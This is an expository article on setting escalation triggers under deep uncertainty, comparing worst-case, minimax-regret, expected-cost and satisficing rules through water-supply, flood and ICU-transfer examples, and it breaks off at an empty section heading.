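# Setting escalation triggers under deep uncertainty: worst-case and minimax-regret rules, and where they mislead

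## What an escalation trigger is, and how one can be chosen without agreed probabilities

An escalation trigger is a value of a monitored indicator, fixed in advance, at which a stronger response begins. Hospitals use triggers to decide when to move a patient from an ordinary ward to intensive care, and flood agencies use them to decide when to raise a dike. Some AI developers have safety policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of capability. Setting the number beforehand means nobody has to argue about it during an emergency, and outsiders can check whether the organisation kept to it. However, somebody has to pick the number before knowing how the patient, the river or the model will behave.

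When everyone trusts the same model and the same probabilities, planners can calculate the average loss under each possible trigger and choose the trigger with the lowest. Planners in water management, infrastructure and public health often cannot do this, because they have several models that disagree or one model that nobody fully trusts. They have borrowed or invented other ways of choosing.

### The parts of a trigger

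Sydney's 2006 water plan contained a simple escalation trigger. During a long drought, the New South Wales government had been considering a desalination plant, which supplies drinking water whatever the weather but is expensive to build. The plan put construction on hold. The state would get the approvals in place but build only if the city's dams fell to around 30 per cent of capacity. *Desalination for Urban Water* (Giurco, Turner and colleagues, 2014) calls this strategy desalination readiness.

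Dam storage is the *signpost* in this arrangement, the indicator that the agency watches to judge whether its present policy still suffices. The *trigger* is 30 per cent, and the *response* is construction. The *lead time* runs from the decision to build until the plant delivers water. The *failure threshold* is the condition in which the present policy no longer meets its objective, here "dead storage", the water that lies too low in a dam for the normal outlets to reach. The planners chose 30 per cent so that builders could finish before the dams got that low. In its simplest form the reasoning is one line of arithmetic:

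trigger = failure threshold + (rate of decline × lead time)

Obtaining approvals early shortens the lead time, which allows a lower trigger. That leaves more time for rain to return before anyone spends the money.

A trigger can lead to a *false alarm*, which means escalating when there was no need, or a *missed alarm*, which means failing to escalate when there was. Sydney had something close to a false alarm, though the trigger never fired. In early 2007 storage was dropping by about half a percentage point a week and a state election was near. According to Giurco and colleagues, the government worried that storage would come too close to 30 per cent during the caretaker period before the vote, and called for tenders to design, build and operate the plant. It signed the full contract when storage was at 57 per cent. Rain followed, and by the end of 2008 storage was above 60 per cent. The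 plant cost A$1.89 billion, opened in 2010, ran for a two-year proving period and then went on standby.

Giurco and colleagues count this as over-investment, and argue that a separate tender for the design alone would have kept more of the option to wait. The 2006 plan allowed the trigger to change over time, so it is debatable whether ministers broke the plan or revised it. The rain is weak evidence about the quality of the decision, because the same contract would have looked prudent if the drought had gone on for three more years.

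### Deep uncertainty, ordinary risk and noise

*Deep uncertainty* means that the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the model of the system or the probabilities of its inputs. Roulette, by contrast, involves ordinary risk, because players can calculate the odds even though they do not know where the ball will land. In *Adapt or Perish*, Walker (2014) also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes in the definition, and places deep uncertainty at the far end of a scale. Near the beginning of the scale, analysts can describe the uncertainty with a forecast and a confidence interval. Further along, they can list several plausible futures but cannot attach probabilities to them. At the deepest level, they know only that the future is unknown.

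Deep uncertainty differs from both measurement noise and natural variability. A gauge may misread the water level by a few centimetres, but if the errors are independent, averaging many readings removes most of them. Rainfall would vary from year to year even if the climate model were exactly right, and statistics can describe that variation. Deep uncertainty remains even when measurements are perfect, because an agency may know to the litre how much water its dams hold today and still not know how fast the level will fall next year. However, if nobody knows how often an instrument gives a wrong reading, the agency is deeply uncertain about the error rate too.

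Sydney's later experience shows how this can set a trigger too low. A planner who works from a single best-estimate model follows what robust optimisers call the *nominal policy*, the one that is best if that model is exactly right. Suppose the failure threshold is 15 per cent of capacity and a plant takes two years to build. If the model has storage falling by 7.5 points a year, the trigger is 15 + 2 × 7.5 = 30 per cent. Sydney Water and WaterNSW's *Greater Sydney Drought Response Plan* (2026) reports that the city's dams lost more than 50 per cent of total storage in two and a half years, between mid-2017 and February 2020. That is roughly 20 points a year, which would put the trigger at 15 + 2 × 20 = 55 per cent. At that rate, if an agency started building at 30 per cent, storage would reach the failure threshold in nine months, 15 months before the plant was finished.

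The lead time multiplies any error in the modelled rate of decline. If the model understates the decline in storage by one point per year, a two-year lead time puts the trigger two points too low, and a ten-year lead time puts it ten points too low. Careful modellers can still make this error because they fit the model to recorded droughts, and the next drought may be unlike any of them. Sydney Water and WaterNSW acknowledge that storage can fall faster than they had previously observed and planned for, which leaves less time than earlier droughts had suggested.

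The two utilities have since changed their signposts. Dam levels still mark the stages of the response, with preparation expected to begin as storage approaches 75 per cent, active measures near 60 and the extreme-drought stage near 30. But the agencies may move earlier if other indicators point that way. One of these is the predicted time until storage would reach 15 per cent in a hypothetical drought. It is in the same unit as the lead time, so an official can compare the two directly. The prediction still depends on a model, and somebody has to decide how bad the hypothetical drought should be.

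### Four criteria

Decision theorists lay out such a problem as a table. In Helgeson's *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018), each row is an available act, each column is a state of the world, and each cell holds the consequence of that act in that state. Below, a column is a *scenario*, one complete assumption about how the system behaves and what happens to it, and C(x, s) is the cost of option x in scenario s. The four criteria are different ways of reducing a row of costs to one number.

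- Expected cost: choose x to minimise Σ p(s) · C(x, s), summed over all s. Weight each scenario's cost by its probability p(s) and take the lowest total.
- Worst-case rule: choose x to minimise max over s of C(x, s). Find each option's highest cost and take the option for which it is lowest.
- Minimax regret: choose x to minimise max over s of [C(x, s) − min over x′ of C(x′, s)]. The bracket is the *regret*, the extra cost compared with the best available option in that scenario; take the option whose highest regret is lowest.
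- Satisficing robustness: choose x to maximise the share of scenarios in which C(x, s) ≤ c. Fix a cost ceiling c and take the option that stays under it most often.

The worst-case rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who made it central to his theory of statistical decisions in the 1940s. Leonard Savage, reviewing that theory in 1951, thought the rule far too pessimistic when applied directly to costs and favoured applying it to regret. Satisficing robustness resembles Starr's 1962 proposal to count the futures in which an option does best, but planners later counted the futures in which it does well enough.

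The criteria can diverge widely, as an invented example shows. A city may order a desalination plant when storage falls to 60, 45 or 30 per cent. In the first scenario, rain returns when the dams are at 40 per cent. By then the city has paid for a whole plant if it used the 60 per cent trigger, signed a contract it can cancel for a fee if it used the 45 per cent trigger, and ordered nothing if it used the 30 per cent trigger. In a slow drought, the plant is ready in time whichever trigger the city uses, and ordering later is somewhat cheaper. In a fast drought, ordering late leads to a severe shortage.

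| Order the plant at | Rain returns | Slow drought | Fast drought | Highest cost | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 20 |
| 45% | 6 | 19 | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| 30% | 0 | 16 | 60 | 60 | 36 |

A city that follows the worst-case rule orders at 60 per cent, and one that minimises its highest regret orders at 45 per cent. If the city gives the three scenarios probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the expected costs of the 60, 45 and 30 per cent triggers are 20.4, 12.3 and 10.8, so it waits for 30 per cent. Under satisficing robustness, the choice depends on the cost ceiling. With a ceiling of 25, the 60 per cent trigger passes in all three scenarios and the others pass in two. With a ceiling of 18, the 60 per cent trigger passes in none, and the 30 per cent trigger does best.

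An orthodox decision theorist will object that the city should settle on probabilities, however rough, and minimise expected cost. This is a serious position, and the other criteria don't refute it, but in practice small disagreements about the probabilities can change which trigger is chosen. If the probability of the fast drought is raised from 10 to 15 per cent, with the other two scenarios kept in proportion, the expected cost of the 45 per cent trigger falls below that of the 30 per cent trigger. Few hydrologists could defend either probability against the other. Giving every scenario equal weight doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on how finely the analyst has divided the scenarios. Equal weights favour the 45 per cent trigger here, but they would favour the 60 per cent trigger if the fast drought were split into three variants with identical costs.

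The alternatives also require judgements. Under the worst-case rule, the analyst must decide what to include in the *uncertainty set*, the parameter values or models the method is supposed to protect against, and a single extreme scenario can determine the choice. Satisficing robustness, when it counts scenarios, gives more weight to whatever the analyst sampled most densely. Minimax regret depends on which options are on the list, and this weakness has affected British electricity planning.

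### Three families of method

*Robust optimisation* turns the worst-case rule into a problem that a computer can solve. The analyst defines the possible decisions x, the uncertain quantities u and an uncertainty set U of the values of u to guard against, then solves min over x of max over u in U of C(x, u), where C is the cost. Any constraint, such as a minimum water supply, must hold for every u in U. A larger U makes the solution more cautious. If U contains only the best estimate, the solution is the nominal policy, and enlarging U never lowers the guaranteed cost. The method treats no value in U as likelier than another, and its guarantee does not cover values outside U. In versions with several stages, later decisions can depend on what the decision maker has observed by then, and the solver searches for the best way to base those decisions on the observations.

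Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed *Robust Decision Making*, which starts with a candidate strategy and looks for the conditions in which it fails. Analysts simulate the strategy in hundreds or thousands of scenarios and mark each run as a success or a failure. A data-mining step called scenario discovery then searches for simple descriptions of the failures, typically ranges of a few variables, such as rapid population growth combined with low water savings. Helgeson explains that a useful description should be easy to understand, cover most of the failures and contain few successes, but that improving one of these qualities usually weakens another. The planners then revise the strategy, often by adding a signpost and a planned reaction, and simulate it again. They usually judge strategies by satisficing robustness, sometimes with a limit on regret instead of cost. Helgeson notes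 that applied methods of this kind often have no visible decision rule. They show where each strategy fails and leave the choice to people, which is either their main strength or a way of avoiding the decision, depending on what the user wants from them.

*Adaptive pathways* are sequences of actions joined by triggers. Each action works up to some failure threshold, and planners must switch to another action before the system reaches it. A map of the possible switches shows which later options each early choice keeps open. London's plan for tidal flooding, Thames Estuary 2100, has this structure. According to *APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds* (2021), its thresholds include an average of 50 Thames Barrier closures a year, and engineers have to complete the next improvements before the estuary reaches them. The trigger comes before the threshold by the lead time of the works, which can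 be decades for large projects. On current projections the end-of-century option has to be operational by 2070, so planners have moved the deadline for choosing it from 2050 to 2040 to leave time for planning and approval, according to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. Walker describes a closely related method, Dynamic Adaptive Planning, which puts more weight on preparation. Planners complete the studies, engineering design and financial arrangements for a response before its trigger is reached and keep them ready for use, and Sydney's readiness strategy followed the same logic.

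### Choosing an action and choosing a rule

All four criteria can rank either one-time actions, such as building the plant now or not building it, or rules that map signals to actions. A rule is written δ(y), where y is the signpost reading and δ(y) is what the agency does in response. "Build when storage falls to 45 per cent" is a rule, and so is every row in the table above. The same rule can lead to different actions. For example, under the 30 per cent trigger the city builds nothing if the rain returns and builds a plant in either drought.

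Suppose the city could also commit now to a single action. Ordering the plant today costs 25 in every scenario, while never ordering it costs 0, 50 and 90. Measured against the best option in each scenario, the highest regret is 25 for ordering today, 66 for never ordering and 6 for the 45 per cent trigger. The trigger does better than either single action because the city doesn't need to know in advance which scenario it is in. It can partly work that out from the falling water level, while there is still time to act.

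A robust optimiser choosing a single action x solves min over x of max over u of C(x, u), where u is the state of the world and C is the loss. Choosing a rule δ, which assigns an action to each reading y of a signal, changes the problem to min over δ of max over u and y of C(δ(y), u), where y ranges over the readings that can occur together with u. A single action is a rule that ignores the signal, so if observing the signal adds nothing to the loss, the best rule can never have a higher worst-case loss than the best single action, though it may not have a lower one. If the uncertainty set allows any reading to occur in any state of the world, a worst-case planner gains nothing by observing the signal. Even a moderately unreliable alarm can lose much of its value under some of the criteria.

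Walker makes the same division for plans. A plan has static robustness if it gives acceptable results across a wide range of conditions without changing, and dynamic robustness if it is built to change when conditions do. He distinguishes both from resistance, which means planning for the worst possible case, and which he expects to be very costly and still vulnerable to surprises. He thinks long-term plans under the deepest uncertainty will generally have to be adaptive. The argument is persuasive, but much less so when the signpost does not give warning in time.

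Philosophers may find none of this new, because Savage's theory counts any assignment of consequences to states as an act, and that already includes rules with triggers. Helgeson replies that real decision makers do not have an unlimited list of acts, and that somebody has to think of an option before anyone can rank it. In his example, a plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport, a rise of more than 10 per cent in the fleet's emissions would trigger higher landing fees for the dirtier aircraft. An airport that compared only raising the fees with leaving them alone would never have considered this plan, whichever criterion it used.

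The costs in each row of the table apply only if the city does what that row prescribes. Sydney's plan had a 30 per cent trigger, but the city signed at 57 per cent. An agency may depart from its rule for political reasons, as Giurco and colleagues think happened in Sydney. The criterion itself can also lead to a departure, because if the agency reapplies the worst-case rule or minimax regret after each reading, the action that now looks best can differ from the one it set at the start.

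## One imperfect alarm under four decision rules

A simple version of the trigger problem, with invented numbers, has two states, two actions and one signal. A situation is either safe or dangerous, and an agency must escalate or wait without knowing which it is. Escalating brings a loss of 4 in either state. Waiting brings no loss if the situation is safe and a loss of 10 if it is dangerous. Before deciding, the agency can check an alarm, which sounds with probability 0.8 if the situation is dangerous and 0.1 if it is safe.

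The agency knows how often the alarm errs, so those errors are ordinary risk. The deep uncertainty is about the state, because nobody knows how probable danger is. Wald's approach averages over the alarm's errors within each state and assigns no probabilities to the states. If the agency escalates only when the alarm sounds, its expected cost in the safe state is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. In the dangerous state, the cost is 4 when the alarm sounds and 10 when it stays silent, so the expected cost is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2.

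| Rule | Expected cost if safe | Expected cost if dangerous | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always escalate | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Follow the alarm | 0.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Never escalate | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The agency could also do the opposite of what the alarm suggests, but in both states that costs more (3.6 and 8.8) than following the alarm.

### Why a worst-case planner ignores the alarm

Under the worst-case rule the agency always escalates, because 4 is the lowest figure in the last column. A better alarm would not change this if it still sometimes stayed silent in the dangerous state. Let q be the probability that the agency escalates in that state under any given rule. Its expected cost there is 4q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 6q, which equals 4 only if q = 1. With an alarm that sometimes misses danger, the agency can reach q = 1 only by escalating whether or not the alarm sounds. Even with a detection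 rate of 99 per cent, following the alarm has an expected cost of 4.06 in the dangerous state, which is still above 4, so a worst-case planner rejects it.

Even a perfect alarm would have no value to this planner. Following it would cost 0 in the safe state and 4 in the dangerous one, so the highest cost would be 4, the same as if the planner escalated every time.

Savage (1972, first published 1954) made this objection in *Foundations of Statistics* with the example of a man who wonders whether his ladder is defective. He loses 1 for certain if he throws it away and buys a new one. Using it loses him 10 if it is defective and gains him 1 if it is sound. Under the worst-case rule he throws it away "no matter what tests tend to show that it is sound", which Savage thought absurd.

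He also discusses an example by the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann. A forecaster watches a coin land as many times as one likes, then states a probability f that the next toss will be heads and receives a penalty equal to the squared error. If the coin's true probability of heads is h, the expected penalty is (f − h)² + h(1 − h). No forecaster can avoid the second term, which is largest, at 0.25, for a fair coin. Forecasting one half gives an expected penalty of exactly 0.25 for any coin, while any other forecast gives a higher one if the coin is fair. The worst-case forecaster therefore says one half, even after a thousand heads in a row.

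The same problem arises in economics when a health planner chooses between treatments using data from a randomised experiment, a choice Manski (2004) studied in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*. If the planner knows how well the existing treatment works, and the new one might be worse, the worst-case rule keeps the existing treatment however well the new one does in the trial. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove a more general version in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*. Stated in terms of costs, their result is that an action is optimal under the worst-case rule, whatever the data show, if its highest cost occurs in a state where it is also the best action. Escalating meets this condition in the alarm example because its highest cost is 4, which occurs in the dangerous state, where escalating is the best action.

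The worst-case rule favours whichever action has the smaller worst-case loss, so it can lead to inaction as well as to the constant action seen in the alarm version. In the medical version, suppose escalating means an operation, with a loss of 10 if the patient turns out not to need it and no loss if they do, while waiting has a loss of 4 either way. The worst-case planner would then never operate on the basis of any test that can give a false positive.

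### Where the result stops

The condition can fail if, for example, escalating costs 5 when the situation is safe and still costs 4 when it is dangerous, perhaps because people who evacuate for nothing are slower to leave the next time. Always escalating then has its highest cost, 5, in the safe state, where waiting would have been better. Following the alarm costs 0.5 if safe and 5.2 if dangerous, so an agency limited to the three rules in the table still always escalates, by a margin of 0.2.

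The agency can do better by randomising. Suppose it always escalates when the alarm sounds and escalates with probability r when the alarm is silent. Its expected cost is then 0.5 + 4.5r in the safe state and 5.2 − 1.2r in the dangerous one. Both equal about 4.21 at r ≈ 0.82, and no other rule has a lower highest cost. Some of the improvement from 5 to 4.21 comes from randomising alone, since an agency without an alarm could bring its highest cost down to 4.55 by escalating with probability 10/11. The alarm accounts for the rest, about a third of a point.

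If an unnecessary escalation cost more than 5.2, following the alarm would beat always escalating, even without randomising. So a worst-case planner does not ignore data in every problem, but does when the response costs about the same whether or not it was needed, as is the case for many triggers. Sydney's desalination plant, for example, would have cost about as much if the drought had continued.

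### Minimax regret with the same alarm

With the original costs, the best available action costs 0 if the situation is safe and 4 if it is dangerous. Always escalating therefore has regrets of 4 and 0, following the alarm has 0.4 and 1.2, and never escalating has 0 and 6. Following the alarm has the smallest maximum regret, 1.2, so the agency chooses it.

Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that in a choice between two actions, regret is the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the resulting loss. A false alarm has probability 0.1 and wastes 4, so its regret is 0.4. A missed alarm has probability 0.2 and loses 6 more than escalating would have, so its regret is 1.2. Because missed alarms carry the larger regret, the agency can lower its maximum regret slightly by sometimes escalating when the alarm is silent. If it escalates in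 one of every six such cases, both regrets equal 1.0, which is the lowest maximum regret any rule can reach.

The two criteria disagree because the agency pays a cost of 4 in the dangerous state whatever it does. The worst-case planner counts this cost, so the dangerous state looks bad even when the agency acts correctly, and saving money in the safe state can't offset it, whereas minimax regret subtracts the cost. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, says that the worst-case rule optimises against states in which outcomes are very bad, whether or not actions affect them, while minimax regret optimises against states in which the decision makes a large difference. In the coin example, subtracting the unavoidable penalty leaves (f − h)², and the forecaster now learns from the tosses. After 100 tosses, the highest regret is about 0.002,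 compared with 0.25 for someone who always says one half.

This result also depends on averaging over the alarm's errors. If the agency guarded against the worst reading as well as the worst state, it would assume that the alarm stays silent whenever there is danger. The highest regret from following the alarm would then be 6, and minimax regret would also lead the agency to escalate every time.

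In practice, a planner usually has a small sample of past cases and no exact error rates. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, calculated the exact minimax-regret rules for choosing between two treatments. In many cases they were close to simply picking whichever treatment did better in the sample, though they differed significantly in small samples and under some sample designs. He also found that if the planner sorts patients by some characteristic and assumes nothing about how the groups are related, the rule uses only a group's own data to choose its treatment. As the number of groups grows, many have no observations, and the rule still does not use the results from other groups. An agency that sorted its past emergencies very finely would have the same difficulty, because its records on one type of emergency would not affect its decisions about another.

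Savage believed that only the cost version of the rule could lead people to ignore extensive evidence. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, disputed this with an example in which a minimax-regret planner ignores information that a worst-case planner uses. He also proved that for any problem with two final actions and at least three states, there is a possible experiment that a minimax planner would ignore, even if the costs are already expressed as regrets. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, replied that the two criteria are still not equally bad. In some problems, including the alarm example, no experiment has any value to a worst-case planner, whereas some possible experiment always has value to a minimax-regret planner. Sadler's reply seems right, but a planner has to use the signal that exists, and Parmigiani's result means that signal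 may be one a minimax-regret planner would ignore.

### When nobody knows the detection rate

So far the agency has known that the alarm detects 80 per cent of dangers. Suppose instead that the agency keeps a log of past dangerous events, but the log records the alarm's response to only 40 per cent of them. The alarm sounded in half of those. If it missed all the other events, its overall detection rate is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If it caught them all, the rate is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The log is consistent with any rate in between.

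Econometricians call this *partial identification*. In his 2026 paper, Manski distinguishes it from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows. An agency that collected ten times as many events with the same gaps in its log would still have a range from 0.2 to 0.8. Researchers often avoid the problem by assuming that the missing cases resemble the recorded ones, which would give a detection rate of 0.5 here. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It might be wrong for an alarm because staff may be more likely to write up an event if the alarm alerted them to it.

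The assumption about the detection rate also determines what the agency does. If the rate is 0.5, following the alarm has a highest regret of 0.5 × 6 = 3, which is better than the 4 for always escalating. If the rate could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the highest regret from following the alarm rises to 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, reached at a detection rate of 0.2, and always escalating is better. Always escalating is the better choice whenever the lowest possible detection rate is below one third.

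| Rule | Highest regret, detection rate 0.8 | Highest regret, detection rate 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always escalate | 4 | 4 |
| Follow the alarm | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Never escalate | 6 | 6 |
| Best randomised rule without the alarm | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Best randomised rule with the alarm | 1.0 | about 2.29 |

The last two rows show how much the alarm reduces regret for an agency that is willing to randomise. Without an alarm, the agency would escalate with probability 0.6 and have a regret of 2.4 in both states. An alarm with a known detection rate of 0.8 reduces this to 1.0. When the rate is unknown, the agency minimises its highest regret by escalating on every alarm and on about 52 per cent of silences, but that regret is still about 2.29. If the detection rate could be as low as 0.1, the alarm might sound no more often in danger than in safety, and the agency's highest regret would be 2.4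 with or without it.

The agency is acting as though the detection rate were 0.2, although that is only the edge of the range it considers possible. Stoye proved a similar result for medical trials in his 2007 paper. In his model, the planner can observe only a share of the target population, for example because the trial used volunteers, and the remaining patients may respond differently. When that share is unknown, the planner can achieve minimax regret by assuming the share is at its lowest possible value. If the share could be zero, the planner can ignore the trial and choose a treatment by tossing a fair coin. Stoye concluded that the worst-case rule's tendency to ignore data may not be the most compelling reason to prefer minimax regret, and the alarm example supports him. Minimax regret makes good use of a signal whose error rates the agency knows, but much of that advantage disappears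 when the error rates are deeply uncertain.

Extra data can't fix this. When the planner can observe at most half of the population, the highest regret in Stoye's analysis doesn't depend on the sample size. On a scale where outcomes run from 0 to 1, a planner who can observe 40 per cent of the population has a highest regret of 0.3, whether the sample has ten patients or ten thousand. Repeated alarm readings would have the same limitation if they all shared one unknown detection rate.

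Randomising is a problem for a trigger, which is supposed to be a definite number. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider a policy maker who has trial results from other countries and must decide whether to adopt the policy at home. The policy maker assumes that the policy's effects in two countries differ by at most some multiple of the distance between the countries' characteristics. If the effect at home could differ from the effect in the most similar country by more than about 1.25 standard errors of that country's estimate, no rule of the form "adopt if the weighted estimate exceeds this value" minimises the maximum regret. Under the optimal rules, the probability of adoption rises gradually with the estimate. Infinitely many rules are optimal, and they can give different recommendations for the same data.

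An agency responsible for many similar sites could apply such a rule by escalating at a fraction of them. Manski recommends this kind of diversification for treatments because it limits the damage from either mistake. With only one dam, the fraction becomes the probability of escalating, and officials would find it hard to defend a random decision to wait if a disaster followed. In practice, most would choose among the first three rows of the table, where doubt about the detection rate is enough to make them stop using the alarm.

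### Expected cost and cost ceilings

An agency willing to assign danger a probability p has an average loss of 4 if it always escalates, 0.4 + 4.8p if it follows the alarm and 10p if it never escalates. Escalating is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 40 per cent, because waiting then has an average loss of more than 4. Following the alarm gives the lowest average loss for any p between about 8 and 75 per cent. Outside that range the alarm should not change the decision, because a probability that starts below 8 per cent stays under 40 even after the alarm sounds, and one that starts above 75 stays over 40 even after silence.

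So the agency doesn't need a precise probability. Experts who put the danger at 10 per cent and at 70 per cent would agree to follow the alarm. At 20 per cent, the average loss is 1.36 from following the alarm, 2 from never escalating and 4 from always escalating. If that estimate is about right, the worst-case planner, who always escalates, incurs nearly three times the necessary loss on average.

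An unknown detection rate matters less here than under minimax regret, because only the average of the possible rates affects expected cost. If that average is 0.5, the agency should follow the alarm when p is between about 12 and 55 per cent. Even if the rate were known to be only 0.2, the alarm would be worth following when p is between 25 and 43 per cent. However, the agency has to supply an average for a rate it claims not to know.

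The agency also ignores the alarm outside these ranges. Sadler, defending minimax regret, makes the related point that a planner with probabilities would never pay for some relevant experiments. But such a planner ignores only alarms that are too weak to change the decision. At p = 5 per cent, a sounding alarm raises the probability of danger to about 30 per cent, which isn't enough to justify escalating. A more accurate alarm would justify it, but the worst-case planner would ignore that alarm too.

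Satisficing robustness is a poor guide in an example this small. With a ceiling on expected cost between 0.4 and 4, following the alarm ties with never escalating, since both pass in the safe state and fail in the dangerous one. Between 4 and 5.2, only always escalating passes in both states. Between 5.2 and 10, following the alarm also passes in both, so it ties with always escalating. No ceiling on cost makes following the alarm the single best rule. A ceiling on regret does if it is at least 1.2 and below 4, because the other two rules then fail in one state each. Whether the agency uses its alarm therefore depends on whether it limits cost or regret, a choice that may look like a technical detail.

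### Irreversible misses

A defender of the worst-case rule can object that the example understates the harm of a miss. If waiting in the dangerous state means that a patient dies or a city floods, the agency can't make up for the loss by saving money in safe periods. The agency also faces the choice repeatedly. With a detection rate of 0.8, an agency that relies on its alarm through ten dangerous episodes has an 89 per cent chance of missing at least one.

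This can be tested by varying the cost of a miss, M, which was 10 in the original example. The highest regret from following the alarm is 0.2 × (M − 4). Once M is above 24, this exceeds 4, the highest regret from always escalating, so minimax regret also favours always escalating. Expected cost favours always escalating if the probability of danger is above about 16 per cent when M = 100, or above about 2 per cent when M = 1,000. Both criteria become more cautious as the possible loss grows.

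The worst-case rule gives the same answer at every value of M above 4. At M = 5, a missed danger costs only 1 more than escalating would have. Following the alarm then costs 0.4 if the situation is safe and 4.2 if it is dangerous, but the worst-case planner still escalates every time, at a cost of 4, to avoid the extra 0.2. The severity of a miss can't justify the rule, because the rule's answer doesn't depend on how far M exceeds 4. An agency that faces irreversible losses can set a larger M and use one of the other rules.

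If no finite M is large enough for certain losses, as some people will argue, the agency should accept no avoidable chance of a miss and should always escalate. That policy is correct only if escalation reliably prevents the loss and causes no irreversible harm of its own. Often this isn't true, as when an evacuation kills frail people.

Savage thought the minimax rule, by which he meant minimax regret, was sometimes reasonable. It appealed to him when the most he could lose under it was small and the alternatives could lose many times as much in states that common sense doesn't dismiss. He might have a rough probability that favoured another action, but not trust it enough to act on it. At M = 100 this reasoning supports always escalating, which has a highest regret of 4, against 19.2 for following the alarm and 96 for never escalating. At M = 10 it supports following the alarm, with a highest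 regret of 1.2 against 4 and 6. Savage thought that problems with such small guaranteed losses are common in practice because observation often takes few resources compared with what is at stake. A planner who applies the worst-case rule directly to costs, as in the ladder example, gives up the guarantee of small regret.

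## Moving hospital patients to intensive care: how a worst-case model lowers the trigger

Patients on a hospital ward sometimes deteriorate suddenly and need an emergency transfer to the intensive care unit (ICU). They tend to do worse than patients who enter the ICU directly, so doctors would like to move them before the crisis. But ICU beds are scarce, and some patients who are moved early would have recovered on the ward.

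In *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020) looked for the best trigger for early transfer, using records from 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. When they allowed for errors in their estimates of how patients' health changes, the worst-case rule selected a lower trigger than the one that was best under the estimates themselves, so more patients went to intensive care. The journal version, *Robustness of Proactive Intensive Care Unit Transfer Policies* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. Whether robust planners act sooner depends on which parts of the problem they treat as uncertain, and another calculation in the 2020 preprint points the other way.

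The signpost is a risk score that the hospitals' computers update every six hours from vital signs, laboratory tests and other records. It estimates the probability that a patient will need the ICU or die on the ward within the next 12 hours, and staff receive an alert when that probability exceeds 8 per cent. They may respond by monitoring the patient more closely, giving fluids or arranging a transfer. For simplicity, the study divides the scores into ten levels, from 1 for the healthiest patients to 10 for the sickest, and treats immediate transfer as the only response.

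### One patient in six-hour steps

The preprint models a single patient with a *Markov decision process*, a model of repeated choices in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken. The states are the ten scores and the four ways a ward stay can end. Every six hours the hospital sees the score and either transfers the patient, which ends the process, or waits. If it waits, the patient may keep the same score, move to any other, recover and go home, die on the ward, or "crash" and need an emergency transfer.

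Each outcome has a value, which the preprint calls a reward. Every six-hour period on the ward is worth 100, and the endings have these values in the experiments:

| How the time on the ward ends | Value |
|---|---|
| Recovery | 5,000 |
| Early transfer to the ICU | about 3,797 |
| Crash and emergency transfer | about 1,867 |
| Death on the ward | 600 |

The two transfer values are averages over survival and death. In the model, a patient has a 0.09 per cent chance of dying after an early transfer and a 47.6 per cent chance after a crash. The model follows a single patient, but it takes some account of other patients' need for beds by giving recovery a lower value when it uses more ICU time. Recovery on the ward, which uses no ICU bed, has the highest value, followed by recovery after an early transfer and then recovery after a crash.

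The exact numbers are judgements, and Grand-Clément and colleagues rely mainly on their order. That order isn't quite consistent, because they rank death after an early transfer above death after a crash in their theory but below it in their experiments. The inconsistency has little effect, since swapping the two values would barely change the value of an early transfer and would lower the value of a crash by about 95.

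Later outcomes count for slightly less, with a discount factor of 0.95 per period. Transferring now is therefore worth 100 + 0.95 × 3,797, or about 3,707, whatever the score. Waiting at score i is worth

100 + 0.95 × Σ T(i, j) · V(j), summed over all j,

where T(i, j) is the probability of moving from score i to state j in the next six hours, and V(j) is the value of being in state j if the hospital chooses well from then on. The hospital transfers the patient if 3,707 is the larger number. For example, if a patient were certain either to recover or to crash in the next period, the hospital should transfer them when the chance of recovery is below about 62 per cent.

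### When a trigger is the best rule

The best policy in such a model need not be a trigger. It could be to transfer patients at scores 4 and 7 but leave those at 5 on the ward. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that some trigger is at least as good as any other policy if three conditions hold:

- Recovering and going home in the next period is worth at least as much as staying on the ward forever.
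- The expected reward from leaving the ward in the next period, by recovery, crash or death, does not rise with the score.
- The probability of staying on the ward for another period falls by at least a certain proportion with each step up in the score.

Together, these conditions make waiting less valuable as the score rises. Early transfer has the same value at every score, so once it is better than waiting, it remains better at all higher scores. Without the conditions, this can fail. In an artificial two-score example in the preprint, the sicker patients have the better prospects if they stay, and the best policy transfers only the healthier ones.

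Grand-Clément and colleagues report that the condition on staying holds in the Kaiser data, but this is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The required proportion is the value of transferring now divided by the value of recovering in the next period, which is 3,707 / 4,850, or about 0.76. The chance of staying would therefore have to fall by about a quarter at each of the nine steps between scores, so more than 90 per cent of patients at score 10 would have to leave the ward within six hours. Across all ten scores, at least 40 per cent of patients would have to leave in each period. Patients who never entered the ICU stayed in hospital for 81 hours on average, which suggests they left much more slowly than that.

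The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a trigger may still be the best policy if they fail. But the experiments relied on the proof and compared only the 11 possible triggers, from transferring everyone to transferring no one, so it is safer to read their results as the best triggers than as the best policies of any kind.

### Which errors the planner guards against

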